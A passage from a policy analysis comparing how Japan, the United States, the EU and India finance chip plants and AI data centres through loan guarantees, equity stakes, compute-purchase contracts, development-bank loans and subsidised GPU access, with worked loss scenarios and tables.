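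The state would then be protecting the banks in two ways. The IPA would repay up to 80% of their loans, and its shares would lose their value before the banks lost anything on the other 20%. The extra equity happens to equal the unguaranteed part of the loans, ¥400 billion. This equity would act partly as first-loss cover, so the banks' risk would be smaller than the 80% guaranteed share suggests. They would also have less reason to check Rapidus carefully, although ¥400 billion is still a large sum for three banks to lose.

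The case for additionality is much stronger here than in Lanarkshire, however, because commercial banks would be very unlikely to lend ¥2 trillion to a company with no committed customers unless the state took most of the risk.

### What the state gets in return

Japan's rights over Rapidus come from the shares it owns, and the guarantee adds none. METI has designed the shares to give the state little say while Rapidus is doing well but a great deal if it gets into trouble.

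In normal times, the IPA's share of the votes can exceed that of the largest private shareholder by at most one percentage point, which makes it the largest single voter by a small margin. In February 2026 it held 11.5% of the votes, although it had provided more than a third of the paid-in capital, because the rest of its shares carry no votes. METI says that managers need to be able to decide quickly, and that a visibly state-run company might have trouble winning customers and investors for political or diplomatic reasons. Most of the customers Rapidus is negotiating with are foreign.

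In a crisis the IPA can convert its non-voting shares into voting ones. METI's April 2026 briefing to the same subcommittee sets out the test. At least one of these must have happened:

- Rapidus is likely to run out of money, or to owe more than it owns, in the short or medium term, even after trying to improve.
- Its main executives cannot do their jobs for a long period.
- It has falsified its accounts, broken the law, seriously breached a contract or lied to the government.

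The IPA must also have talked to the company and seen no real prospect of improvement, and the industry minister must consent. The first condition lets the state act before a default, which a guarantor normally can't do. The fund behind the Lanarkshire loan may get a vote among the creditors if DataVita gets into trouble, but it cannot replace DataVita's managers.

METI wants the IPA to hold two thirds of the votes after converting, or as close to that as possible, so that it can pass major resolutions without any other shareholder. Whether it gets there depends on how much private investors put in, and the crisis power is strongest if they add nothing. If everyone pays the same price per share, the state's ¥250 billion out of ¥425 billion gives it about 59%. The extra ¥400 billion would take this to 79% if no private investor added anything. But if private equity reached the ¥1 trillion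 target, the state would have only about 39%, enough to block a major resolution but not to pass one. On these figures, another ¥150 billion of private money would bring the state's share down to two thirds, although the state could raise it again by contributing equipment.

The IPA also holds one golden share, which gives it a veto over important decisions such as dissolving the company or changing its articles. It can use the veto if a decision would threaten economic security or the government's chip policy. This could matter if Rapidus fails. FACTA has suggested that TSMC may end up running the Hokkaido site, and the government might want to refuse such a sale or set conditions on it. But the veto can't bring in customers or improve the yield, and none of the published tests concerns what customers use the chips for.

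The last control is the Diet, Japan's parliament. Each year METI has to submit to it the budget for new investments or guarantees, after discussing the amounts with banks, investors and its expert subcommittee. METI also makes support after fiscal 2026 depend on Rapidus's progress and on how much private money it has raised. This gives the state several chances to stop adding support, but refusing the next stage would not normally cancel a guarantee on money banks had already lent.

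### What a failure in 2029 would cost

Suppose Rapidus borrows the full ¥2 trillion, receives all the planned state money and fails late in fiscal 2029 before repaying any of the loans. This scenario leaves out interest and any equipment the state contributes.

- Research contracts: ¥2.65 trillion
- State equity: ¥0.65 trillion
- Guarantee: 80% of ¥2 trillion, or ¥1.6 trillion

The total is ¥4.9 trillion, or about $31 billion. How much the state would get back depends mainly on the factory's sale price. The table assumes that the IPA and the banks share losses in proportion and that the state's shares become worthless.

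| Share of the loans recovered | State pays on the guarantee | Banks lose | State's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | ¥1.6tn | ¥0.4tn | ¥4.9tn |
| 25% | ¥1.2tn | ¥0.3tn | ¥4.5tn |
| 50% | ¥0.8tn | ¥0.2tn | ¥4.1tn |

The guarantee accounts for at most a third of the total. Even a good recovery doesn't change the result much, because the research money is the largest part and the state never expected to get it back. Some of the value of that spending would survive in trained engineers and technical knowledge.

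The government can still decide whether to provide nearly half of this sum. It has approved ¥2.35 trillion of research funding and paid in ¥250 billion of equity, a total of ¥2.6 trillion. The other ¥2.3 trillion consists of next year's research contract, the extra equity and the guarantee. The guarantee is by far the largest of the three, and on the current timetable the government will have to start deciding on it before Rapidus has produced chips in volume.

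The guarantee would also make it harder for the government to stop funding Rapidus later. Suppose Rapidus needs a ¥500 billion rescue in 2029, and a default would cost the IPA ¥1.2 trillion. Even if the factory were worth nothing else to Japan, the rescue would save money on average if it had more than about a 42% chance of preventing the default. The government would therefore have a reason to keep funding a weak project, whereas without a guarantee it could judge the rescue on the factory's merits. The ministry that proposed the project would also be advising on the decision.

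The likelihood of failure is a matter of judgement. If the yearly chance of default were 10% and 75% of the loan went unrecovered, the formula used for Lanarkshire would give an expected loss of ¥120 billion a year, or 7.5% of the amount covered. Few companies would pay a guarantee fee that high, so if the risk is close to this level, the guarantee contains a large subsidy.

### The American loans

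The United States also offered chip makers loans, under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Congress provided $39 billion for manufacturing incentives and let the Commerce Department use up to $6 billion of it to cover the cost of direct loans and loan guarantees. The department estimated that this could support up to $75 billion of lending, which implies an average lifetime cost to taxpayers of about 8% of the amount lent. At that rate, Japan's ¥1.6 trillion would cost taxpayers about ¥130 billion, but Rapidus is a much riskier borrower than the established companies that received most of the American offers.

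The large offers were for direct loans, but companies wanted the grants more. In March 2024 the department proposed up to $8.5 billion in grants and up to $11 billion in loans for Intel, but the final award that November was up to $7.86 billion in grants and no loan. Intel could already borrow from investors, so a government loan was presumably worth much less to it than a grant. TSMC's award still included a loan of up to $5 billion, along with $6.6 billion in grants.

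In August 2025 the US government converted $8.9 billion of support that Intel had not yet received into a stake of about 10% in the company. It took no board seat, agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, and got the right to buy another 5% if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip-making business. This resembles Japan's approach of staying passive unless something specific goes wrong, but Japan decided what powers it would have before paying for its shares, while the United States negotiated a stake in exchange for money it had already promised.

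Neither Intel nor Rapidus fits Saxena's rule of thumb for guarantees well. Intel was creditworthy enough to manage without a state loan. Rapidus can't raise ¥2 trillion without state support, but that is largely because nobody yet knows whether it can repay the money.

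## Guaranteeing the customer instead of the loan: the EU's AI gigafactories

Rapidus has trouble borrowing partly because no customer has committed to buying its chips. Companies that want to build very large AI data centres in Europe have a similar problem. The European Union and its member states plan to help by signing contracts to buy computing time over five years, which the builders can show to their lenders. The EU will not guarantee the loans themselves.

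Each of the EU's AI gigafactories must eventually hold the equivalent of at least 75,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to the *Tender Specifications* (2026) of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the EU body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers. JUPITER, the most powerful of those supercomputers for AI, has the equivalent of about 24,000. The EU wants up to seven gigafactories, at an estimated cost of €4–5 billion or more each. All seven together would cost less than a tenth as much as the Ohio campus for which Nvidia discussed guarantees.

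### From a €20 billion fund to a purchase contract

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, announced InvestAI, an investment plan that was to include a €20 billion fund for gigafactories. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories State of Play & Way Forward* (2025), a draft presented to EuroHPC's governing board that May, outlined a plan for up to five sites. Public grants would cover up to 35% of the cost of the computing equipment, and an "InvestAI Facility" would act as a guarantee programme to draw in private capital. The draft mentioned buying computing time only as one of several other possibilities.

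The Commission still described the plan as "co-investing with industry players" in its July 2025 proposal for the necessary law, which the Council of the EU published. Two months later, von der Leyen told the European Parliament that the private sector's response had been "overwhelming", as quoted in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) by the think tank Open Future.

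EuroHPC opened the formal call on 30 July 2026. By then the plan had grown to seven sites and no longer included grants. The tender describes the public authorities as a "strategic anchor customer" whose role is otherwise limited. The €20 billion is now the sum that the EU hopes private companies will invest, on top of up to €10 billion of EU and national money, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026).

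### Money committed and money hoped for

The EU has committed about €1 billion of the €30 billion headline figure, or roughly 3%.

| Source of money | Amount | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU budget for 2021–2027 | €1 billion | Committed to the first stage |
| Member states, first stage | At least €1 billion | Some states are still completing their budgets |
| EU budget for 2028–2034 | Up to €4 billion | Depends on a budget the EU has not yet adopted |
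| Member states, second stage | About €4 billion, to match the EU | Indicative |
| Private investors | €20 billion or more | Expected |

The call has two lots. Lot 1 is for four medium-sized sites, which start with at least 25,000 chips and grow to 75,000. Lot 2 is for three large sites, which start with 40,000 and grow to 100,000. (Chip counts are in H100 equivalents, so a site with newer chips needs fewer of them.) For the first stage, the EU will buy €100 million of computing time from each medium site and €200 million from each large one. For the second stage, it hopes to buy up to €400 million more from each medium site and up to €800 million more from each large one.

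The contract binds the EU only to the first stage, but bidders have to plan both, and the tender requires them to assume in their financial projections that the second-stage money arrives in full. These projections can therefore make a bidder's finances look sounder than the contract justifies.

Some of the national money may also come from the EU, since states can pay their share out of EU recovery or regional funds. This doesn't matter to the builder, but it makes the split between EU and national money a poor measure of how much each government is risking.

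### The two options in Regulation 2026/150

The legal basis is *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the EU, 2026), which came into force in January 2026 and provides two ways to support a gigafactory.

Under the first, the EU pays up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and EuroHPC owns a matching share of it for at least five years from the start of operations. If EuroHPC later transfers its share to the consortium (the group of companies that runs the site), the consortium gives EuroHPC computing time equal to the share's remaining value. If the site closes instead, the consortium pays for dismantling it.

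Under the second option, the EU owns nothing but promises to buy computing time worth up to the same 17%, again for at least five years. Under both options, the member states must at least match the EU's contribution, and the consortium finances everything else, including the running costs. The public's share of the computing time is proportional to what it has paid.

In guidance published before the call, EuroHPC JU still expected to let each bidder choose between the two. It intended to make them equally valuable by raising the purchase price to reflect the consortium's cost of capital, because money paid over five years is worth less than the same amount paid at the start. A consortium could also have asked for payment in advance, provided a bank guaranteed to repay the EU if the consortium failed to deliver.

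The July call kept only the purchase option. EuroHPC does not seem to have explained why. One likely reason is that a buyer of computing time pays nothing until the site works, while a co-owner pays during construction and ends up with chips that lose value quickly. Another is that the purchase contract fits the EU's stated aim of having industry lead and leaving no site dependent on public subsidy. State-aid law, which restricts subsidies to companies, was probably not decisive, since EuroHPC had planned to offer both options within the same procurement.

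Because the public money arrives over several years, it is worth less to the builders than the same amount paid at signing. The tender limits the EU's total purchases to 17% of the equipment cost, apparently without the increase for the cost of capital that EuroHPC had planned. If the EU and the states buy €1.36 billion of computing time in equal quarterly payments over five years, starting 18 months after signing, the payments are worth only about €930 million at signing to a consortium whose capital costs 10% a year.

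### What the purchase assures

That €1.36 billion is the most that public buyers would spend on a large site with €4 billion of computing equipment. The EU's share is 17%, or €680 million, and the states match it, bringing the total to 34%. If the states offer more than the EU, EuroHPC cuts their share to match, unless the extra money complies with state-aid rules. A medium site with the same equipment would get at most €1 billion, because the EU's purchases there are capped at €500 million over both stages and the states' share is the same.

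The consortium has to sell the remaining capacity on the market. On Epoch AI's estimates, the yearly cost of owning and running an AI data centre is about 28% of the price of its computing hardware, or about €1.1 billion here. The public buyers would pay about €272 million a year, roughly a quarter of that. If the next EU budget provides nothing, the consortium would presumably stop at the first stage, with perhaps €1.6 billion of equipment and yearly costs of about €450 million. The public buyers would then pay €80 million a year, or about 18%.

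Either way, the contracts secure less than a quarter of the revenue the site needs. CoreWeave's lease in Lanarkshire, by contrast, covers all of that site's capacity. A bank would want to see other customers before lending much to a gigafactory.

In return for its money, the public gets the use of chips and managed services, such as ready-made environments for training models and access to models already running on the site. Public bodies and innovative small companies would use the EU's share free of charge, so this part of the scheme resembles India's subsidised GPU hours. Bids are also scored on the price per hour, and the tender asks for the kind of discounts that large long-term customers get.

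In return, the public buyers take on a price risk, because each bidder has to fix its prices for the whole contract. If the market price of the same service fell by 20% a year, the public would pay €1.36 billion for computing worth about €910 million, or about 50% more than the market price. If computing became scarcer, the public would pay less than the market price. According to preliminary slides in EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), the authorities could also resell time they do not need, which would reduce their losses if their own users' demand fell but other buyers wanted the hours.

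### Compared with a credit guarantee

Unlike a credit guarantee, the EU's contract promises only one source of income, and only once the site is running.

| Event | Credit guarantee of the Lanarkshire type | EU purchase commitment |
|---|---|---|
| The builder runs out of money before opening | The guarantor pays its share of the missed loan payments | The public buyers pay nothing; owners and lenders bear the loss |
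| The site opens but most of its capacity stays unsold | The guarantor pays if the borrower defaults | The public buyers pay for their own hours and no more |
| Public users need less time than planned | No effect | The public buyers still have to pay for the time they promised to buy |
| The operator stops working in its third year | The guarantor pays, and takes over the lenders' claims for that amount | Payments stop, and the public buyers have to find computing time elsewhere |

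Payments begin only after the site passes a technical audit, so the consortium and its lenders bear the construction risk. The site has to open within 18 months of signing, less than half the 42 months that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated for a typical 100-megawatt data centre in Germany. The first stage of a gigafactory needs only 15 to 50 megawatts, but bidders will probably still need sites that already have permits and a grid connection.

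If a consortium went bankrupt a month before opening, the public buyers would have lost time but no money. They would hold no chips and no claim on the building. A guarantor that had paid the banks would have taken a loss, but would have a right to part of the proceeds from selling the assets. Under the ownership option, the EU would already have spent money on equipment. Its five years of ownership under the Regulation begin only when operations start, so what it held before then would depend on the contract.

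The EU does have two other protections. A public governance body, made up of the Commission and the states that are paying, must approve any change in a gigafactory's ultimate control and any major financial restructuring. This gives officials a say while the company is still negotiating with its creditors, but probably little once lenders have started to seize assets.

The members of a joint bid are also each liable for the whole contract, so EuroHPC could pursue the richest of them. But EuroHPC would prefer bidders to set up a new company for the project, which may own little else. If a bidder relies on another firm's finances to qualify, EuroHPC can require that firm to sign the contract too, or to guarantee to EuroHPC that the bidder will perform it.

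A guarantee costs the state money if the project fails, while a purchase commitment costs it money if the project succeeds. A finance ministry has to budget for purchases from the start, so purchase commitments are harder to treat as free.

Moral hazard is also much smaller. Banks that rely only on the purchase contract when lending to a gigafactory would lose their own money in a default, so they have a strong reason to check the builder's plans. But they may decide not to lend. The contract doesn't protect them if the site never opens, which is often lenders' biggest worry about a new kind of project.

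### Loans and guarantees from the EIB and InvestEU

The European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's long-term lender, is supposed to fill some of this gap. Under the May 2025 draft, the EIB would lend to gigafactories, and its subsidiary, the EIF, would invest equity through other funds. Both would also advise consortia on how to make their projects acceptable to banks. National promotional banks, which are state-owned development lenders, could also lend or buy shares.

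The draft placed this help under InvestEU, a programme in which the EU budget covers part of the losses that the EIB and other public lenders make on risky investments. InvestEU cover for a gigafactory would be a true credit guarantee, but it would protect the EIB and only indirectly benefit commercial banks lending to the same site. The draft also allowed member states to add their own money to InvestEU to support more lending.

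Winning the July 2026 tender does not entitle a bidder to any of this. Bidders are asked how they will close any remaining gap in their financing, "including anticipated support from the InvestAI Facility" and the EIB Group, and they get points for a credible answer. The EIB would presumably judge each loan on its merits.

If these loans are made, the EU's exposure will extend beyond the purchase contracts. Suppose the EIB lent €500 million to the large site in the example, with InvestEU covering half of any loss, and the site failed before opening with nothing recovered. The purchase contract would cost nothing, but the EU budget would pay €250 million. The EIB, which the member states own, would lose the other €250 million, bringing the total public loss to €500 million.

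### Who buys the rest

Public buyers cover at most a quarter of a gigafactory's costs, so it needs other large customers. The tender allows foreign customers, including "hyperscalers" (the biggest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google). It also exempts the services they run there from the EU's general conditions on sovereignty, including the rule that data must stay in the EU.

Open Future objects that the companies with enough demand to make such sites viable will probably include those whose dominance the sovereignty policy is meant to reduce. In a letter that March, the industry association EAIF (2026) had similarly argued that giving non-European companies publicly funded computing capacity was inconsistent. It wanted the EU to reserve capacity for European users, with priority for start-ups, small firms and research institutions.

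The Commission's case in the tender is mainly financial, since large cloud companies can help a site open quickly and cover its costs in the first years, while European demand is still growing. Bidders must present a plan with deadlines for adding more European users. They must also screen end users across the whole site, including the part that a foreign cloud company rents. The governance body must approve any access agreement with a non-European entity that raises security concerns.

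Evidence from the European market supports the Commission's point about finance. Open Future itself cites a Commission impact assessment that found data-centre operators often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts pay back the investment faster. EAIF's proposal would remove the customers that banks trust most, so the EU would need to buy a much larger share itself or guarantee some of the loans.

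But the Commission's argument gives no reason to expect that European users will later replace the foreign ones. A hyperscaler that signs a long contract in 2027 could still occupy most of the site when the public contracts end. The scoring does little to discourage this. Financial feasibility counts for 40% of the quality score, and a long contract with a rich customer helps a bid on that criterion. "EU added value", which covers sovereignty, counts for about 12%, although some technical criteria also touch on sovereignty.

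The case for additionality is weaker if a hyperscaler is ready to rent most of a site, because the builder could probably borrow without the EU's help and the public purchase would mainly pay for computing time that was going to exist anyway. Additionality is likely to be highest for sites that plan to sell mostly to small European companies, which are also the sites lenders will find least attractive.

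Open Future's second objection is that betting on very large sites steers European AI towards the kind of work that needs them. This seems harder to answer than the first, because it would apply whatever the customer's nationality. If European companies turn out to want smaller or more specialised facilities, the public buyers will have committed to five years of the wrong kind of supply.

### The state of the call

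In October, the Commission extended the deadline for bids from 12 November 2026 to 3 December after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of offers is weak evidence of low interest, since companies often submit large bids at the last minute and the original deadline was still three weeks away.

On 5 November EuroHPC again moved the deadline for medium-sized sites, to 4 February 2027, but kept the deadline for large sites at 3 December. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that member states needed more time to complete their budgets and submit commitments. Every bid needs a commitment from the state that will host the site, so a delay in one finance ministry can hold up a consortium. EuroHPC does not yet appear to have announced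 how many bids it received for the large sites.

Some governments were ready earlier. Portugal has offered up to €200 million for computing time at a site in Sines, and its state-owned promotional bank is steering the bid, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). A state needs exactly that amount to match the EU's first-stage purchase from one large site.

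In November five companies announced a joint bid for sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, reports that Nokia would supply the network and that the AI cloud companies Nscale and Verda would provide the platforms for training and running models. The partners had not yet chosen the Swedish site. Under the tender rules, one site alone must reach 75,000 chips. If the others stay small, most of the assured income would go to the largest site, because the EU will divide its purchases in proportion to each site's chips.

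The EU's money for the first stage comes from a budget that ends in December 2027. If EuroHPC picks the medium-sized sites in spring 2027 and they use their full 18 months, they would open in late 2028. The EU and the member states would make their first payments only then.

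## State bank loans and a partial guarantee fund: India

In India a state bank makes the loans, whereas the EU leaves lending to banks and hopes its purchase contracts will persuade them to lend. The Indian government has also created a small fund for partial guarantees, put more money into a state-backed investment fund, offered foreign cloud companies a long tax exemption and subsidised computing time for researchers and start-ups. Of these measures, the loans carry the most credit risk and the computing subsidies almost none.

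Indian budgets count money in crore, or tens of millions. In September 2026, ₹1,000 crore was worth about $104 million.

### NaBFID's loans to data centres

The government set up the National Bank for Financing Infrastructure and Development (NaBFID), a development bank, in 2021. By September 2026 it had approved loans of more than ₹3,000 crore ($313 million) each for at least four data centres, or at least ₹12,000 crore in total, according to Business Standard's *Nabfid sanctions over ₹3,000 crore loans for data centres amid AI push* (2026). Borrowers have up to five years before repayment starts, then ten years to repay.

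A loan that the bank has approved may not have been paid out yet. By December 2025, NaBFID had approved about ₹303,000 crore across all sectors but paid out only ₹109,000 crore, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Infrastructure Financing in India* (2026).

The delay before repayment, known as a moratorium, suits a data centre because the site earns nothing during construction and may take years to fill. The table uses the example of a company that borrows ₹3,000 crore and repays it in ten equal yearly payments. The interest rate is assumed to be 9% a year because NaBFID's rates are not public. The table compares a loan without a delay to two versions of the five-year delay, one in which the company pays interest during the delay and one in which the bank adds the interest to the debt. It is unclear which version NaBFID uses.

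| ₹ crore | No delay | Five-year delay, interest paid | Five-year delay, interest added to debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment, years 1–5 | 467 | 270 | 0 |
| Yearly payment, years 6–10 | 467 | 467 | 719 |
| Yearly payment, years 11–15 | 0 | 467 | 719 |
| Debt after five years | 1,818 | 3,000 | 4,616 |
| Total paid | 4,675 | 6,025 | 7,192 |
| Value today of all payments, at 15% a year | 2,346 | 2,072 | 1,795 |

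If the company pays interest during the delay, its owners have to find about ₹990 crore less in the first five years. The last row shows what this is worth if the company would otherwise raise the money from shareholders who want a 15% return. The delay then saves about ₹275 crore in today's money, or 9% of the loan. If the bank instead adds the interest to the debt, the saving is about ₹550 crore, or 18%. The company saves in today's money because it pays later, even though it pays much more interest in total.

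The delay doesn't have to cost NaBFID anything if 9% is a fair price for the risk, but the risk lasts longer. After five years, NaBFID's borrower would have repaid nothing, while a borrower with no delay would have repaid about 40% of the loan. If the loan paid for chips, they could lose most of their value as security before the first repayment. NaBFID's managing director, Rajkiran Rai G., said that data centres have good cash flows despite long construction periods, which sounds more like lending against buildings than against chips.

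If a borrower defaults, NaBFID bears the whole loss on its own loan, unless it has unannounced cover. This avoids the moral hazard of a guarantee, but the government owns the bank, so taxpayers would still bear a large enough loss.

The case for additionality rests on the length of the loans. Rai said NaBFID was seeing good demand from hyperscalers. A data centre with a hyperscaler as a customer could probably borrow from a commercial bank, though perhaps not for 15 years. The government created NaBFID partly to fill a gap in long-term non-recourse lending, in which the lender can claim against the project but not its parent company. The government has also classed data centres of at least 5 megawatts as infrastructure, which is meant to give them easier access to cheaper loans, as *Government accords infrastructure status to data centres with over 5 mw capacity* explains.

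The state can also guarantee NaBFID's own borrowing. A2Z Taxcorp's *Finance Ministry notifies 0.1% concessional rate for NaBFID government guarantees* reports that the bank pays a fee of only 0.1% for government guarantees on borrowing from multilateral institutions, sovereign wealth funds and other approved foreign lenders. Such a guarantee would protect the foreign lender against NaBFID's default, so a data centre's failure would trigger it only if the failure contributed to that default.

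NaBFID wanted to raise ₹100,000 crore in the year to March 2027, about 40% of it from abroad, and was preparing a ten-year dollar bond. It is unclear whether the government will guarantee it. If the bond funded a 15-year loan with repayments starting after five years, about 60% of the loan would still be outstanding when the bond fell due, and NaBFID would have to borrow again to cover that amount.

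### The Infrastructure Risk Guarantee Fund

In the 2026–27 budget, the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, announced an Infrastructure Risk Guarantee Fund that would give lenders "prudently calibrated partial credit guarantees" during construction. According to Construction World, the idea came from a committee under NaBFID, and the fund was likely to follow an existing scheme for small businesses. NaBFID is a large infrastructure lender, so the fund would protect it too.

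The budget gave the fund ₹1,000 crore. Shortly before, Outlook Business' *Budget 2026* had reported that the government was considering ₹25,000 crore. Indian Infrastructure's *Partial credit guarantee soon for Rs 5 trillion infrastructure projects* described another version, which would have had ₹10,000–15,000 crore and covered 5–10% of a project's cost for two or three years.

The fund now has a set of rules, although the government does not appear to have published the full text. Business Standard's *Shaping the infra risk guarantee fund* (2026), a column by Vinayak Chatterjee, sets them out:

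- The project must be under construction and cost between ₹200 crore and ₹5,000 crore.
- It must have a concession agreement with a public authority, meaning a contract that gives a company the right to build and run something for the public.
- The fund pays only for delays that the developer could not control, such as late land purchases, late environmental permits or natural disasters.
- It covers only the part of the extra cost that the project finances with debt, up to 75%, and counts extra costs only up to 30% of the original budget.

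Chatterjee gives the example of a ₹5,000 crore project that runs 10% over budget. The extra cost is ₹500 crore, and the fund pays at most ₹375 crore. If the same project ran 30% over, the payment could reach ₹1,125 crore, which is more than the fund's capital.

The fund's cover is narrower than the guarantee in Lanarkshire, which pays when the borrower defaults for any reason. A lender to an Indian project would get nothing from the fund if the tenant went bankrupt or the computing market collapsed.

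Most private data centres probably don't qualify. Their owners usually buy or lease land and sell to private customers, so they have no concession from a public authority. The size limit of ₹5,000 crore (about $520 million) would also exclude many of them, since it would cover only about 12 megawatts of data centre, including chips, at Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt. A data centre that a company built for a state government under a concession might qualify if it were small enough.

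Verma (2026), in *Infrastructure Risk Guarantee Fund*, criticises the fund from the left, arguing that it creates moral hazard and makes the public bear the losses while investors keep the profits. This was a reasonable worry before the government had written the rules. It applies less to the design Chatterjee describes, because the fund pays mainly for delays that public authorities cause, and lenders still bear the risk that a finished project cannot find customers.

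Chatterjee, by contrast, argues that the fund does too little. It protects lenders but gives the developer no direct relief, even though both suffer from the delay, so Chatterjee suggests paying the money to the project company as a one-off grant. Chatterjee also considers the fund far too small. Private investors might put ₹25 trillion into Indian infrastructure over five years. If a tenth of that went to projects that overran by the maximum 30%, the fund would face claims of ₹56,250 crore. Chatterjee recommends capital of about ₹50,000 crore.

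On the same assumptions, the fund would pay out ₹2.25 for every ₹100 of project cost it covered, so ₹1,000 crore would be enough for about ₹44,000 crore of projects. The earlier plan aimed to cover ₹500,000 crore. The government could add money later, though Indian law caps the guarantees it can give. NCGTC, the trustee company that runs the fund, manages fifteen other guarantee trusts, many for students and small firms, with a combined commitment of ₹94,222 crore in November 2025. Infrastructure is a very small part of what the Indian state guarantees through NCGTC.

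### State investment, tax relief and chip plants

The National Investment and Infrastructure Fund (NIIF) buys shares in infrastructure companies. It pools money from the government and outside investors, including the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and Canada's largest pension fund, and its main fund has invested in new data centres. In June 2026 the cabinet approved another ₹30,000 crore for NIIF, doubling the government's commitment to ₹60,000 crore (about $6.3 billion), according to IANS's *Cabinet approves additional Rs 30,000 crore for NIIF to boost infra investment* (2026). Most of this will go into a new infrastructure fund that covers transport, energy, cities and electric vehicles as well as digital infrastructure, and none of it is reserved for data centres.

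Because NIIF is a shareholder, a rupee it invests in a data centre carries more risk than a rupee lent by NaBFID. The government owns only 49% of the company that manages the fund, so its influence over individual investments is probably limited. NaBFID may also lend to companies in which NIIF holds shares, and the state would then lose on both the loan and the shares if the project failed.

The tax exemption carries no credit risk. It covers foreign companies that use Indian data centres to sell cloud services worldwide, and it runs from the 2026–27 tax year to 2046–47, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026). The foreign company must rent the data centre from an Indian company and sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller, and both Indian companies pay Indian tax as usual. If the data-centre company belongs to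 the same group as the foreign company, it can declare a profit of 15% of its costs without detailed checks by the tax office. A subsidiary with yearly costs of ₹1,000 crore would pay tax on ₹150 crore.

The government justifies the tax exemption by citing the large upfront cost of data centres, the long wait for income and the competition between countries for investment. But it also says that nearly $70 billion of data-centre investment was already under way in India, with another $90 billion announced. If so, some of the companies that benefit would have come anyway. The cost of the exemption is also hard to estimate, because it depends on which companies would have come without it and how much tax they would have paid.

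Indian operators including Yotta and ESDS objected that the exemption favoured foreign rivals. Outlook Business' *Domestic Data Centres to Get Same Tax Benefits as Foreign Firms* reports that the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, then promised them equal treatment.

The original rules required the government to approve each foreign company and each data centre. A bill introduced in the summer of 2026 would remove both approvals. IANS's *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026) quotes the industry association Nasscom, which did not want the approvals to become "a route to impose wider investment, capacity, or sourcing conditions". Removing them would give companies more certainty, but the government would lose an obvious opportunity to ask for something in return.

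India supports chip plants mainly through its semiconductor programme, whose second phase received ₹1,000 crore in the 2026–27 budget for chip-making equipment, materials, chip design and training. This is far less than the ¥2 trillion of loans that Japan wants to guarantee for Rapidus, and none of the announced measures is a loan guarantee for a factory. The budget of a separate scheme for electronic components rose from about ₹22,000 crore to ₹40,000 crore. India will continue to import its advanced AI chips for the foreseeable future.

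### Subsidised computing time: IndiaAI

The IndiaAI Mission, a national programme, spends nearly half of its budget of more than ₹10,000 crore on computing. The government selects private cloud companies through competitive bidding and lists their chips on a shared portal, where researchers, start-ups, small firms and public bodies can apply to use them. By June 2026 the portal offered more than 38,000 GPUs at around ₹65 (about $0.70) an hour, according to *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026).

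The ₹65 figure seems to apply to the cheaper chips. The Centre for Society and Policy (2026), a research centre at the Indian Institute of Science, gives list prices of about ₹116 an hour for lower-tier chips and ₹150 for high-end ones. The government pays up to 40%, which reduces these prices to about ₹70 and ₹90. Large international cloud companies charge ₹325–363 an hour for Nvidia's older A100 chip without a long contract. Most of the gap therefore comes from Indian providers' low bids, and a smaller part comes from the subsidy.

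Applicants for a subsidy submit a proposal, which a committee scores on clarity, national importance, social benefit and the team's experience. The largest award went to Sarvam, a start-up building a large language model. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that Sarvam received the use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips from Yotta, with a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore on a project costing ₹246.71 crore. The subsidy covers 40% of the cost, although the same article says the government pays the full computing cost for companies building such models. The state may be covering the rest in some other way, but the figures for the award don't show it.

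The whole ₹246.71 crore, if spent on computing at ₹150 per chip-hour, would pay for all 4,096 chips for about five and a half months. Buying them at the $25,000 to $40,000 each that Fortune quotes would cost roughly ₹1,000–1,600 crore, at least ten times the subsidy, and leave the state owning chips that were losing value.

This is probably one reason why the government subsidises computing time instead of buildings, although it doesn't seem to have explained the choice directly. Its stated aim is broad access for users who can't afford commercial prices. The owner of a subsidised building could rent the computers to whoever pays most, but subsidised computing time goes only to users the government has approved. Private investors and NaBFID were also already financing the buildings.

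However, these subsidies do little to help anyone finance a data centre. CoreWeave's lease in Lanarkshire lasts 15 years and the EU's purchase contracts last five, but IndiaAI limits leases to seven days, according to Abhijeet Kate, a consultant whom Singh interviewed. Kate says this creates a risk for companies adapting existing models. No bank would lend against a seven-day lease. The providers seem to bear the risk of idle chips, since the state pays only for time that users have requested and the government has approved.

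By November 2025 the government had allocated 22,754 of the roughly 34,000 GPUs then on offer, or about two thirds, and had committed about ₹440 crore in subsidies. The 194 registered users included 62 researchers and academic institutions, 42 government bodies and 55 start-ups and small firms. There is no public figure for how many hours the allocated GPUs actually ran. The committed subsidies were less than a tenth of the computing budget, so money was probably not the main limit on use.

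Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that many of the chips are better suited to running models than to training the most advanced ones, and that India's public AI supercomputer, AIRAWAT, has had downtime. He wants contracts that guarantee reliable service, and multi-year commitments for companies that train large models. Longer commitments would also make the programme more useful to lenders, because a provider could show a bank several years of committed income.

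Others disagree about who should get the chips. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India thinks the government should concentrate them on a few strong teams, because scale brings large benefits in advanced AI. Subbarao would start with small, easily obtained allocations for researchers, and worries that a first-come, first-served system would favour institutions whose staff write good proposals.

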